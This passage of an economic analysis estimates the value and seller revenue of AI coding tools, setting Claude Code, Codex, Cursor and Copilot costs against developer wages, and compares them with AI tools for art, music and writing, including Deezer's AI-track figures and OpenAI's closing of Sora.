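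The extra software adds surprisingly little to the totals in the table when the saving is small. At an 11% saving, raising ε from 0.5 to 2 moves the world total only from $141 billion to $153 billion, so a poor estimate of ε matters little. If AI halves the time, the same change moves the total from about $700 billion to $940 billion, and the straight-line demand curve also becomes a worse approximation. If the elasticity of demand stayed at 1 as the cost fell, the gain from halving the cost would be 69% of the wage bill, compared with 62.5% in the formula.

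Optimists about software demand can reasonably object that this formula may undervalue some new programs. It values each additional program at somewhere between its new cost and its old one, which is right if price was the only reason nobody built it. But sometimes a firm couldn't hire a programmer at all, or the person who needed the program was a biologist with no budget and no idea whom to ask. Such a program may be worth many times what it costs to make, and that extra value wouldn't show up in the total wages of professional developers either.

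Cheaper software also doesn't have to mean fewer programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of developers, quality assurance analysts and testers will grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035. If each unit of software took 11% less labour by then, companies would have to produce about 24% more software to employ that many people. Economic growth would account for some of that increase even if prices didn't fall, so the projection is weak evidence about ε, but it does suggest that the government's forecasters don't expect demand to run out.

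### What the tools cost per programmer

According to Anthropic's guidance to companies, Claude Code costs an average of about $13 per developer per active day. For a developer who uses it on all 240 working days a year, that is $3,120, or 1.6% of a $200,000 employment cost. The guidance's monthly range of $150 to $250 implies a slightly lower annual cost, because the average user is active on only 12 to 19 days a month.

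Spending has risen quickly. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, from the time of its Sonnet 4 model, put the cost at $6 a day and $50 to $60 a month. Rojas (2026), in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*, reports that the company changed the daily figure in April 2026, and that a spokesperson said the change reflected real usage data, not a price increase. The monthly cost rose three- to fourfold and the daily cost slightly more than doubled, so people were using the tool on more days and giving it more work each day. The speed of the rise is hard to judge because the old figure had probably been out of date for a while.

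Some users spend far more than the average. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site that went through Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the top 5% of Claude Code users on company plans spent about 20 times as much in the third quarter as users on those plans who didn't use Claude Code. The non-users averaged under $75 a month, so the heavy users spent up to $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year. If the average Claude Code user on a company plan spends $150 to $250 a month, the top 5% account for between 30% and 50% of all company spending on Claude Code.

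A tool pays for itself when the time it saves is worth at least its price. The table shows the time saving needed to break even for an American developer who costs $200,000 and for the average programmer worldwide, who costs $42,000.

| Spending | Cost per year | Break-even saving, $200,000 developer | Time per 40-hour week | Break-even saving, $42,000 programmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot seat, $19 a month | $228 | 0.1% | 3 minutes | 0.5% |
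| Claude Code, average of $13 a day | $3,120 | 1.6% | 37 minutes | 7.4% |
| Claude Code, $30 a day (90% of users spend less) | $7,200 | 3.6% | 1 hour 26 minutes | 17% |
| Claude Code, heavy user at $1,500 a month | $18,000 | 9% | 3 hours 36 minutes | 43% |

The average bill is easy for an American company to justify. Even the low estimate for finished software, a 5% saving, is worth $10,000 a year per developer, more than three times the cost. The middle estimate, 11%, is worth $22,000, of which Anthropic receives about 14%.

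A heavy user's bill of $18,000 a year takes 82% of the value at the middle estimate, and at the low estimate it is nearly twice what the developer saves. Heavy users probably gain more than average, though. If they gain 29%, the high estimate, the saving is worth $58,000 and the bill takes 31% of it. A manager can't tell from the bill alone which heavy users gain that much, so a better test is what the extra spending buys. Moving one developer from the average bill to the heavy one costs another $14,880 a year. To break even, the extra use has to save another 7.4% of their time, about three hours a week.

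Coding tools are much harder to justify financially outside rich countries, where programmers cost less but tokens cost roughly the same. For a programmer who costs $42,000, the average Claude Code bill would use up two-thirds of the savings in the middle estimate. Almost no plausible gain would cover an $18,000 bill at that wage. Sellers therefore can't estimate the market by multiplying an American bill by 30 million programmers, many of whom will use cheaper models or stick to a flat-rate plan.

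### When the AI bill passes payroll

Anthropic has gone much further than any of its customers. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, cites the company's prospectus, which reports that its internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, first exceeded its monthly personnel expense, excluding stock pay, in April 2026. The value of that internal use grew more than 250 times between January and September.

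Neely stresses that Anthropic didn't spend this sum, because it doesn't pay itself retail prices. It hasn't disclosed what the computing actually costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026, or $525 million a month. That must include stock pay, since it averages well over $1 million a year per employee. So the payroll that the retail-price bill exceeded was less than $525 million a month.

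For a buyer paying list prices, an AI bill as large as payroll doubles the cost of the team, so output must more than double before each unit of work gets cheaper. Kwa estimates that Anthropic's researchers produce about 2.5 times as much as they would without AI, which would be enough. At the more cautious estimate of about 2, the buyer would roughly break even. But if internal use had grown at an even rate, it would have doubled every month and reached about 30 times its April level by September. No productivity gain in the evidence could justify paying list prices for that much use. Either most of the growth came before April, or Anthropic runs a lot of work that a paying customer would not find worthwhile, and both are quite possible.

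*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's economists of what the spending bought, found that staff produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new tools. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The study also found that human attention had become the limit. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

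That finding is a reason to doubt that AI bills at other companies will keep growing towards the size of payroll. Six agent hours per human hour produce far less than six times the output, and each additional agent hour gives people more to read. A company can have agents check other agents, and Anthropic's staff are doing a version of this by building monitoring tools, but that uses more tokens too.

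Neely's comparison with wages is still useful for budgeting, although a company can cut its token charges in an afternoon. He recommends giving the spending an owner, a unit price and a cap. A cap such as 5% of employment cost would not affect the average American developer's bill, but would force companies to discuss the large ones.

### What coding earns for the sellers

Anthropic recognised revenue of $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.555 billion in the second and $16.956 billion in the third, according to Sacra. Anthropic's accounts divide revenue only into usage and subscriptions, so any figure for its revenue from code is an estimate.

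Claude Code's run-rate was about $2.5 billion in February, over $6 billion at the end of March, over $10 billion at the end of April and over $14 billion in June, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Anthropic's total run-rate passed $47 billion in May and reached about $65 billion at the end of July, so Claude Code's June run-rate was somewhere between 22% and 30% of the total. These are press estimates, and growth slowed sharply over the summer, to 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August.

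Claude Code is only part of Anthropic's coding revenue, because companies that make other coding tools buy its models by the token. If coding accounts for between a quarter and three-fifths of Anthropic's revenue, it brings in $17 billion to $41 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. The upper limit is a judgement, and it seems high because it would require three-quarters of Anthropic's usage-billed revenue to come from code, when customers also use Claude for support desks, legal tools and document processing.

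OpenAI's figures are vaguer still. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that its business with companies had doubled in the third quarter. Neither gives a revenue figure for Codex. Huxiu reports that Codex had 20 million weekly users in August, but the figure CNBC obtained from OpenAI covers agents for office work as well as code. OpenAI's coding revenue could be anywhere from about $5 billion a year, if each of those users were worth a $20 monthly subscription, to $25 billion, if code made up a little over a third of the company's revenue.

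OpenAI's reported run-rates deserve some suspicion. Huxiu puts the run-rate at the end of July at over $40 billion, while a calculation in Zhao's *OpenAI年化收入提速* comes to nearly $60 billion for the same date.

Cursor's $500 million run-rate dates from October 2025, more than a year ago, and the market has grown several times over since then. A fair guess for its run-rate now is $1 billion to $5 billion. Microsoft doesn't publish separate revenue for GitHub Copilot, but four million to six million paid seats at $19 to $39 a month would bring in about $1 billion to $3 billion a year, before any charges for extra usage.

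| Seller | Coding revenue a year, late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17bn–$41bn | A quarter to three-fifths of the third quarter's pace |
| OpenAI | $5bn–$25bn | 20 million users at $20 a month, up to a third of revenue |
| Cursor | $1bn–$5bn | Assumed growth since October 2025 |
| GitHub Copilot | $1bn–$3bn | Assumed seats at list price |

These revenue figures can't simply be added together, because Cursor spends some of what its customers pay on Anthropic's tokens, and both companies count that money as revenue. The low figure for Anthropic avoids this double counting because it covers only Claude Code. The high one includes model sales to other toolmakers, so it already contains some of Cursor's and Copilot's revenue. The overlap is shrinking because Cursor now has less need to buy from Anthropic, having built its Composer 2.5 model, according to Sacra, on an open model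 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Allowing for the overlap, the four sellers take in about $25 billion to $70 billion a year from code. That total excludes Google, the Chinese companies and many smaller toolmakers, but none of them is likely to change it as much as the uncertainty about Anthropic and OpenAI does.

### How much of the value sellers keep

With 80% of the world's programmers using AI, the middle estimate of the value created is $116 billion a year. Revenue of $25 billion to $70 billion would then be 22% to 60% of that value, which looks too high next to the 14% that the average American user pays. The true gain may be larger than the middle estimate, which uses data from April, or many of the buyers may not be in the count of professional developers. If we take the coding labour that Daniotti et al. counted and scale it up to the whole world in the same way as before,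 the value is $218 billion to $364 billion, and revenue is 7% to 32% of it.

So sellers probably keep between a tenth and a third of the value now, and 20% is a sensible middle figure. Whether they can keep that share depends mostly on prices.

Price reductions on new models and negotiated discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third, according to the filing that Nolan quotes. That is about 3.5% of the third quarter's revenue, and growth in usage added many times that amount. Cost per task can fall much more than list prices. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Those customers have to give the model two-thirds more tasks for revenue from them to stay level, and so far the increase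 in tasks customers give Claude has been much larger than that.

The cheapest competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. American hosting companies already offer its predecessor, Kimi K3, on US servers without keeping customers' data, which removes one of the main objections to using a Chinese model. Buyers who can accept a model about three months behind the best can therefore pay little more than the cost of running it.

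Customers are also complaining. The consultancy Forrester, in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, says some organisations have already pulled back because of usage costs. Zhao reports that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told staff that heavy users of Claude Code get large bills and then look for alternatives. Taylor was promoting a rival product, but his reasoning is sound, because heavy users have the most to save by switching.

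Contracts do little to keep those users from leaving. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Morningstar that Anthropic's revenue looked "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". According to Sacra, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September, which is less than three months' revenue. Large buyers also have bargaining power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, counts about 250 customers that each spent more than $10 million over twelve months, and the five largest customers supply roughly a quarter of revenue.

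The best-known estimate of the share of value that innovators keep is far below 20%. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that companies kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got nearly all of the rest through lower prices. Sceptics use the figure to argue that AI companies will keep almost none of the value they create.

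But Nordhaus measured profit, and the captured share here is revenue. AI companies spend most of their revenue on computing. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15%, excluding stock pay and some donations. If it keeps 20% of the value as revenue and 15% of that revenue as profit, its profit is 3% of the value. That is already quite close to the historical average, so Nordhaus's estimate doesn't imply that revenue must collapse. The estimate is evidence against any forecast in which sellers keep a large share of the value as revenue and also earn a high profit margin on it.

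Sellers will plausibly keep more of the value they create than innovators usually do. Brookhart and colleagues cite Anthropic's pricing power and gross margins, and expect it to spend the money on staying ahead of both closed and open rivals. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, argues that switching costs and integration with companies' own systems protect it in ways that open-weight rivals can't copy. Anthropic is also convenient to buy from. According to Wallstreetcn, about 48% of its sales in the first half of 2026 went through the big cloud companies' marketplaces, where buyers pay through accounts that their finance departments approved long ago.

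Programmers' wages are a stronger reason. At $200,000 a year, a developer costs nearly $100 an hour, so the average Claude Code bill of $13 a day equals about eight minutes of their time. A rival at a third of the price would save less than $9 a day. If the cheaper model wastes more than about five minutes of the developer's day through an extra failed attempt or a missed bug, the company loses money by switching. As long as developers' time is this expensive relative to the tools, buyers will pay a good deal extra for a slightly better model, and being three months behind will be a meaningful disadvantage.

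The same reasoning applies much less to heavy users. Someone who spends $75 a working day would save $50 by switching to a rival at a third of the price. That is worth half an hour of an American developer's time, and a weaker model has to be noticeably worse to waste that much. The reasoning also applies less where programmers earn less. For someone who costs $20 an hour, the $9 saved on the average bill is worth 26 minutes. The heaviest 5% of users account for a third or more of spending on Claude Code, so Anthropic's most valuable customers are also among the easiest to lose to a cheaper rival.

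High computing costs keep prices up for now. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. As the cheaper capacity arrives, Anthropic will be able to cut prices without losing money, and OpenAI and Google will be under pressure to do the same. The share of the value that AI companies capture would then fall towards the lower end of the range, unless people find much more work to give the agents.

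## Run the same test on art, music and writing

Coding tools bring in roughly $25 billion to $70 billion a year, compared with a middle estimate of $116 billion in value from the world's professional programmers. The test for creative work has the same steps, but the measurements are worse. Designers produce nothing as easy to count as merged pull requests, many musicians and writers work for themselves, and many people who pay for the tools make songs and pictures for fun.

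### Who uses AI in paid work

The largest recent survey covers more than 16,000 creators in eight countries. The Harris Poll ran it in May 2026 for Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the image generator Firefly. Adobe's *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026) reports that 75% describe creative AI as integrated into their work or essential to it.

That percentage leaves out everyone who has never tried the tools. In the previous edition, 86% of creators reported using them (Adobe, 2025). If the share was the same in 2026, about 65% of all respondents would call creative AI integrated or essential. The survey defines a creator as someone who publishes online several times a month and earns money from it. It did not target people with full-time jobs in the traditional creative industries, so it is weak evidence about staff illustrators or orchestral players. An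 earlier survey by Adobe (2024) included creative professionals, but its 2,002 respondents came from an opt-in panel and may not be representative of the profession.

Surveys of people in particular trades find less use. The Game Developers Conference's *2026 State of the Game Industry* surveyed about 2,300 people who work in games, and 36% said they used generative AI in their jobs. Most of those used it for research and brainstorming. About a fifth used it to generate art or other game assets, which is roughly 7% of all respondents. Just over half of respondents thought generative AI was bad for the industry, up from 30% a year earlier.

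Writers are similar. BookBub, a book-promotion company, surveyed more than 1,200 authors in 2025, many of them self-published, and 45% used generative AI to help with their work. Collett (2025), a University of Cambridge study of 258 published novelists in Britain, found that a third used it in their writing process, mostly for tasks such as looking up information.

The German and French music rights organisations GEMA and SACEM surveyed about 15,000 members for a 2024 report and found that 35% had already used AI in their work. The question covered any past use, so the result doesn't show how many used AI regularly. Advertising has the highest figure, partly because it includes people who were only planning to use AI. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, reported in 2025 that 86% of video ad buyers were using generative AI to make video ads or planning to.

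Professionals are also a small share of the people who make art, music and writing. MIDiA Research, which studies the music business, counted about 76 million music creators worldwide in 2023 and expected nearly 200 million by 2030. Only a tiny fraction make a living from music. The rest matter to companies selling subscriptions, but AI saves them no paid hours, so they add nothing to a wage calculation.

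Half is a reasonable middle estimate for the share of paid creative workers who use AI. It is higher than surveys found for novelists and game developers, and lower than the 65% for online creators. The 80% figure used for programmers would be too high.

### What the studies measured

Noy and Zhang (2023) ran the best-known trial of writing, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and brief reports, and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT rated their work 18% higher, with the weakest writers gaining the most.

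Workers who take 40% less time per task can produce 67% more in the same hours. Participants included marketers and grant writers, whose work is close to paid creative writing, but also managers and analysts, whose reports are not part of the creative sector. Like the web-server exercise for programmers, the trial measured one-off tasks. They took about half an hour and needed little knowledge of a particular client, so gains on ordinary work are probably much smaller.

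For *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then judged the stories. They rated those by writers with access to five ideas 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful (roughly, more publishable) than those by people writing alone. The least creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing.

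The stories with AI ideas also resembled one another more, so although each writer was better off, someone reading several of the stories got less variety. The experiment didn't measure time saved, so the gain can't be valued by multiplying hours saved by a wage.

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art*, analysed more than four million works of visual art by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Artists who took up text-to-image tools posted 25% more work, and each view of their work was 50% more likely to earn a "favourite" from another user. If every picture took equal effort, 25% more work would equal a 20% time saving.

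Artists chose when to start using the tools, and some may have started during a burst of ideas, which would exaggerate the effect. Favourites are also free to give. Over time, the adopters' pictures became less novel on average, but the most novel ones became more novel. This suggests that a few artists used the tools to try things that most did not.

The closest thing to a trial of commercial creative work is in advertising. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,310 people with either another person or an AI agent to make ads for a think tank. People working with an agent were 60% more productive per worker, so each ad took 37.5% less working time. Because a pair of people has twice the labour, one person with an agent made about 80% as many ads as two people together.

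People working with agents wrote better text, but pairs of people made better images. Ju and Aral then ran the ads on social media, where they received about five million impressions. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. This is stronger evidence than a grader's score, because a real audience decided whether to click. But participants were working on an assigned task, without a client who might change the brief partway through.

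AI can also imitate literary style cheaply. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with graduates of creative writing programmes at imitating 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the AI worked from ordinary prompts, but they preferred the AI passages when the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works. The typical cost was $81 per author, 99.7% less than a professional would charge.

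Multiplying writers' pay by 99.7% would be a mistake because the $81 buys short passages in somebody else's style, while authors earn money from whole books that people want to read. A publisher that sold the imitations would also risk a lawsuit from the author.

Of the online creators in the 2026 Harris survey, 93% said creative AI helps them produce content faster, but 57% said its output typically needs moderate or extensive editing before they can share it. Adobe did not report hours saved. Its headline figure is that 87% say AI has accelerated the growth of their business or audience, but this can't be turned into a total gain either, because one creator's new followers may have come from another. Among creators who found it harder to stand out than a year earlier, 53% blamed the volume of content.

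In trials by Noy and Zhang and by Ju and Aral, AI cut the time spent on suitable tasks by about 40%. If such tasks take up 30% of a creative worker's week, AI saves 12% of the week. The other 70% goes to clients, research, revision, rehearsals and performances. The 30% is an assumption, as is the 50% share of programming work given to coding in the software estimate.

### More songs than listeners

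Much of the extra code that programmers write with AI never becomes finished software, and music has a similar gap between output and use. The French streaming service Deezer uses software to detect songs made entirely by AI. It now receives nearly 90,000 of them a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The AI songs account for 1% to 3% of streams.

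Daily uploads of AI tracks to Deezer rose from 60,000 in January 2026 (39% of deliveries) to 75,000 in April (44%), according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. Those shares imply about 94,000 other tracks a day in January and 95,000 in April, so human musicians were uploading about as much as before and the AI tracks were additional.

Even this small share of listening overstates the audience for AI songs. Wendel reports that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. If that rate still applies, real people playing AI songs account for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of Deezer's streams. Deezer excludes the fake plays from royalty payments.

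Comparing AI music's share of uploads with its share of listening is a bit unfair to it. A song uploaded this week competes with decades of older recordings, so new human songs also get a smaller share of listening than of uploads. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, where many people find new music. It also sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits if the industry sees AI music as a problem. Even allowing for all this, AI music's share of listening, now less than half a per cent, would probably still be small.

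Streaming brought the record industry about $20 billion worldwide in 2024, according to its trade body, the IFPI. If Deezer's listeners are typical, genuine plays of AI songs would earn about $30 million to $90 million a year.

It is harder to tell why listeners object to AI music. In a blind test for Deezer in 2025, 97% of people couldn't tell two AI songs from one human song, so the sound alone can't be what puts them off. In a newer survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% a year earlier (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). In the same survey, 54% thought it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45% accepted artists using AI to produce, mix or master their music.

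Many people have AI songs in their playlists without knowing it. About 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one, while 74% of streaming users in the survey believed they had none. A single track is enough to be counted, though, so AI music could still be a tiny share of listening.

### Who gains when commissions fall

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) studied the freelance marketplace Upwork after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Freelancers in writing-related occupations got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than freelancers in less affected fields. The release of image generators had similar effects on people selling images. A good record on the site did not protect freelancers from these losses.

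Job postings fell much further than earnings. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, examined about 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for work it could easily do had dropped 21% compared with postings for manual work. The drop was about 30% for writing and about 21% for software. Image generators reduced postings for graphic design and 3D modelling by 17%.

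*Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff et al., 2025) found that demand for skills AI can replace, including writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend. The drop was largest for short jobs. Demand for people who could build chatbots nearly tripled.

These studies measure only the part of the market where clients buy small jobs from strangers. A company that stops posting $50 blog articles may still employ its copywriters. The figures also cover only the first year or so after the tools came out, when image generators still drew hands badly. Better tools could have made the losses larger since then. In the Cambridge study, 39% of novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income.

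Software postings fell too, so a drop in freelance work doesn't by itself separate art from code. The drop does change who receives the value. Suppose a small firm pays an illustrator $200 a month for pictures and replaces her with a $10 subscription. The firm gains $190 and the AI seller gains $10. If the illustrator earns $120 from other work in the freed hours, her net loss is $80 and the total gain to everyone is $120, before the cost of computing. If she finds no other paid work, the total gain is zero, because her $200 has only moved to the firm and the seller.

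In that example the seller receives 5% of the money that changes hands, and the buyer keeps nearly all of the rest. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) reports a similar result in a market for stock images. After the site began allowing AI-generated images, the number of images for sale grew rapidly and buyers bought more, but there were fewer artists who didn't use AI. Buyers gained from the variety, and much of that gain came at the expense of human artists.

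Music creators have a similar worry. According to a study Wendel cites, AI puts nearly a quarter of their revenue at risk by 2028, as much as €4 billion. The study is by CISAC, which represents authors' rights societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. Because the figure is what creators could lose, it should not be added to the value AI creates.

### A smaller wage pool

The payroll survey behind the count of 1.7 million software developers leaves out the self-employed, a serious omission for artists and musicians. This table therefore uses rounded 2024 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, which includes the self-employed. Pay is the median for employees.

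| Occupation | US jobs | Median pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 266,000 | $61,000 | $16bn |
| Art directors | 135,000 | $111,000 | $15bn |
| Writers and authors | 135,000 | $72,000 | $10bn |
| Editors | 115,000 | $75,000 | $9bn |
| Musicians and singers | 170,000 | $42 an hour | $7bn |
| Special effects artists and animators | 70,000 | $100,000 | $7bn |
| Craft and fine artists | 50,000 | $56,000 | $3bn |

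The bureau gives only hourly pay for musicians because so many work part-time, so the table assumes 1,000 paid hours a year. Total pay in the table is about $66 billion. Adding 35% for benefits and other costs, the same rate used for developers, brings it to $90 billion, about a quarter of the $340 billion that American developers cost.

The $90 billion may be too high, because self-employed people get no benefits from an employer and many earn less than the median employee. It may also be too low, because the table excludes photographers, composers, and film editors and camera operators, who would add perhaps $15 billion in pay. The table also leaves out royalties, which are most of the income of successful songwriters and novelists.

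If half of these workers use AI and it saves them 12% of their time, the time saved is worth $5.4 billion a year, which is 12% of the $45 billion those users cost. Extra work that becomes cheap enough to commission adds about $0.3 billion, using the same formula and an elasticity of 1, for an American total of $5.7 billion. If the rest of the world spends the same share of its income on creative workers, the worldwide total is about $21 billion.

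Visual art and design account for about $13 billion of the $21 billion, writing for $6 billion and music for $2 billion. The music figure is probably too high, because musicians and singers earn much of their living by performing, and song generators don't reduce the time a live performance takes.

That is less than a fifth of the $116 billion for programmers. If the share of creative workers who use AI rose from half to 80%, the same as for programmers, the worldwide total would increase to about $34 billion, still less than a third of the programmers' total.

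### What the creative tools earn

Suno turns a written description into a finished song. It has two million paying subscribers and recurring revenue of $300 million a year, according to *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter* (Lazarus, 2026). That is $12.50 per subscriber per month. Suno's users generate seven million tracks a day, so the company earns about 12 cents per track.

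The revenue figure is from February 2026 and is probably out of date. Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, which led Suno's fundraising, told Lazarus that the company had grown fourfold since her firm invested in late 2025, though it isn't clear by what measure. She doesn't expect Suno's users to become stars. She says people make songs purely for their own enjoyment, and she makes them for her son.

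Deezer's figures fit that description. Even if every AI track uploaded to Deezer came from Suno, those uploads would be only about 1.3% of the songs Suno makes each day. Suno already earns several times the $30 million to $90 million that genuine plays of AI songs would bring in worldwide, so its customers must be paying mainly to make music. The wage method excludes this market entirely. If all of MIDiA's 76 million music creators paid what Suno's subscribers pay, they would spend $11 billion a year, but only about 2% of the people who have ever used Suno are paying subscribers.

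Suno may also have to share its revenue with rights holders. Warner Music settled its copyright suit in November 2025, but Sony and Universal were still suing in July 2026 and had asked to add more than 61,000 songs to their complaint. Streaming services pass on roughly two-thirds of their revenue to rights holders. At that rate, Suno would keep about $100 million of its $300 million in revenue.

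ElevenLabs, which generates speech, is the largest of the specialist companies. *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites one person quoted by Bloomberg, who said the company's recurring revenue reached $700 million in November 2026, up from $600 million in September. A $33 billion valuation would be 47 times that revenue, more than double the multiple at which Anthropic listed.

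Much of that money has nothing to do with art. ElevenLabs (2026) says that companies supply 55% of its revenue and that voice agents, which handle tasks such as refunds and insurance renewals, are driving much of its growth. Some of those companies will be publishers and game studios, so 55% isn't an exact measure of the non-creative share. But customer-service calls are clearly outside the creative sector, and investors who value ElevenLabs as a creative company are counting revenue from those calls as creative revenue.

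The figures for other sellers are older. Disney and Universal, which are suing the image generator Midjourney, put its 2024 revenue at $300 million in their complaint. Runway, which makes video tools, was aiming for $300 million of annualised revenue in 2025. Adobe said in September 2025 that its AI-first products had passed $250 million a year. That is a little over 1% of the company's revenue, and it includes an assistant for reading PDF documents.

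| Seller | Product | Revenue a year | Date and kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Speech | $700m | November 2026, from one person |
| Suno | Songs | $300m | February 2026 |
| Midjourney | Images | $300m | 2024, from a lawsuit against it |
| Runway | Video | $300m | Target for 2025 |
| Adobe, AI-first products | Images, marketing, documents | over $250m | September 2025 |
| Synthesia | Video for businesses | about $140m | January 2026 |

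These six total about $2 billion a year, or $1.6 billion without ElevenLabs' revenue from companies. The true total must be higher, since several figures are more than a year old and the table omits Canva, Google and many smaller sellers. Doubling the $2 billion to $4 billion allows for that.

It also leaves out general chatbots, which writers use more than specialist tools, but chatbots probably add little. If all 250,000 writers and editors in the American table paid $20 a month for one, sellers would receive $60 million a year.

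Sellers of creative tools earn $2 billion to $4 billion, or 10% to 19% of the $21 billion in value. For coding, the share is 22% to 60% if only professional programmers count, and 7% to 32% if scientists and analysts who write code count too. Sellers of creative tools keep a smaller share than coding sellers if only professional programmers count, and a similar share if the other groups are included. Their share of the value from professional work must be lower than 10% to 19%, though, because much of their revenue comes from hobbyists. Coding tools earn six to 35 times as much revenue as creative tools.

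### OpenAI closes Sora

OpenAI had the best chance to make video generation a mass business. Its Sora app, released in September 2025, let people put themselves into short AI-generated videos. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had and topped the charts on Apple's App Store. By January 2026, monthly downloads had fallen by 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

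On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal ended before either company paid anything. The Decoder gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the service that let other companies build on Sora. OpenAI also dropped plans to add video generation to ChatGPT.

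Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff the week before that the company was "orienting aggressively" towards high-productivity uses such as coding and pausing its "side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Tangermann's *Slopped Out* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the main reason was a shortage of computing power. According to the report, OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and enterprise products based on its next model, and Sora's bills and copyright problems mattered less.

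Sacra's *Why Sora failed* estimates that Sora cost $15 million a day to run. A ten-second clip took about 40 minutes on a graphics chip and cost $1.30. Running Sora for a year would cost about $5.4 billion, more than the $2 billion to $4 billion that the creative sellers earn in total.

The estimate of $15 million a day looks high. At $1.30 a clip, that pays for 11.5 million clips a day, and Sacra puts the app's audience at about five million people a month. They would have had to average more than two clips each per day, though many had stopped opening the app. Some of the cost may have come from outside the app, through ChatGPT or companies that paid to use the model. If Sora cost a fifth as much, about $1 billion a year, it would still have needed more than three times Suno's revenue to break even.

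OpenAI's decision shows only that it expected more from those chips in coding and enterprise work. Video may still be profitable, and Google and xAI carried on with video models. In October, The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* described video AI as "enjoying a quiet renaissance" and reported that the start-up Utopai had passed a valuation of $1 billion.

Sora may come back. According to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), OpenAI was negotiating in October to hand it to a start-up founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former finance chief of Dropbox, who plan to sell it to film-makers as a professional tool. The two sides hadn't settled terms, and it wasn't clear whether the start-up would get the model itself. Professional film-makers are a much smaller audience than the app's five million users,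 but a studio that pays people to shoot and edit footage has a reason to spend $1.30 on a clip.

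## Explain why coding earns more than creative work

OpenAI gave up Sora because it expected the same chips to earn more from coding and business customers. On the Claude Enterprise plan, the top 5% of Claude Code users spend about 20 times as much as people who don't use Claude Code, who average under $75 a month, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

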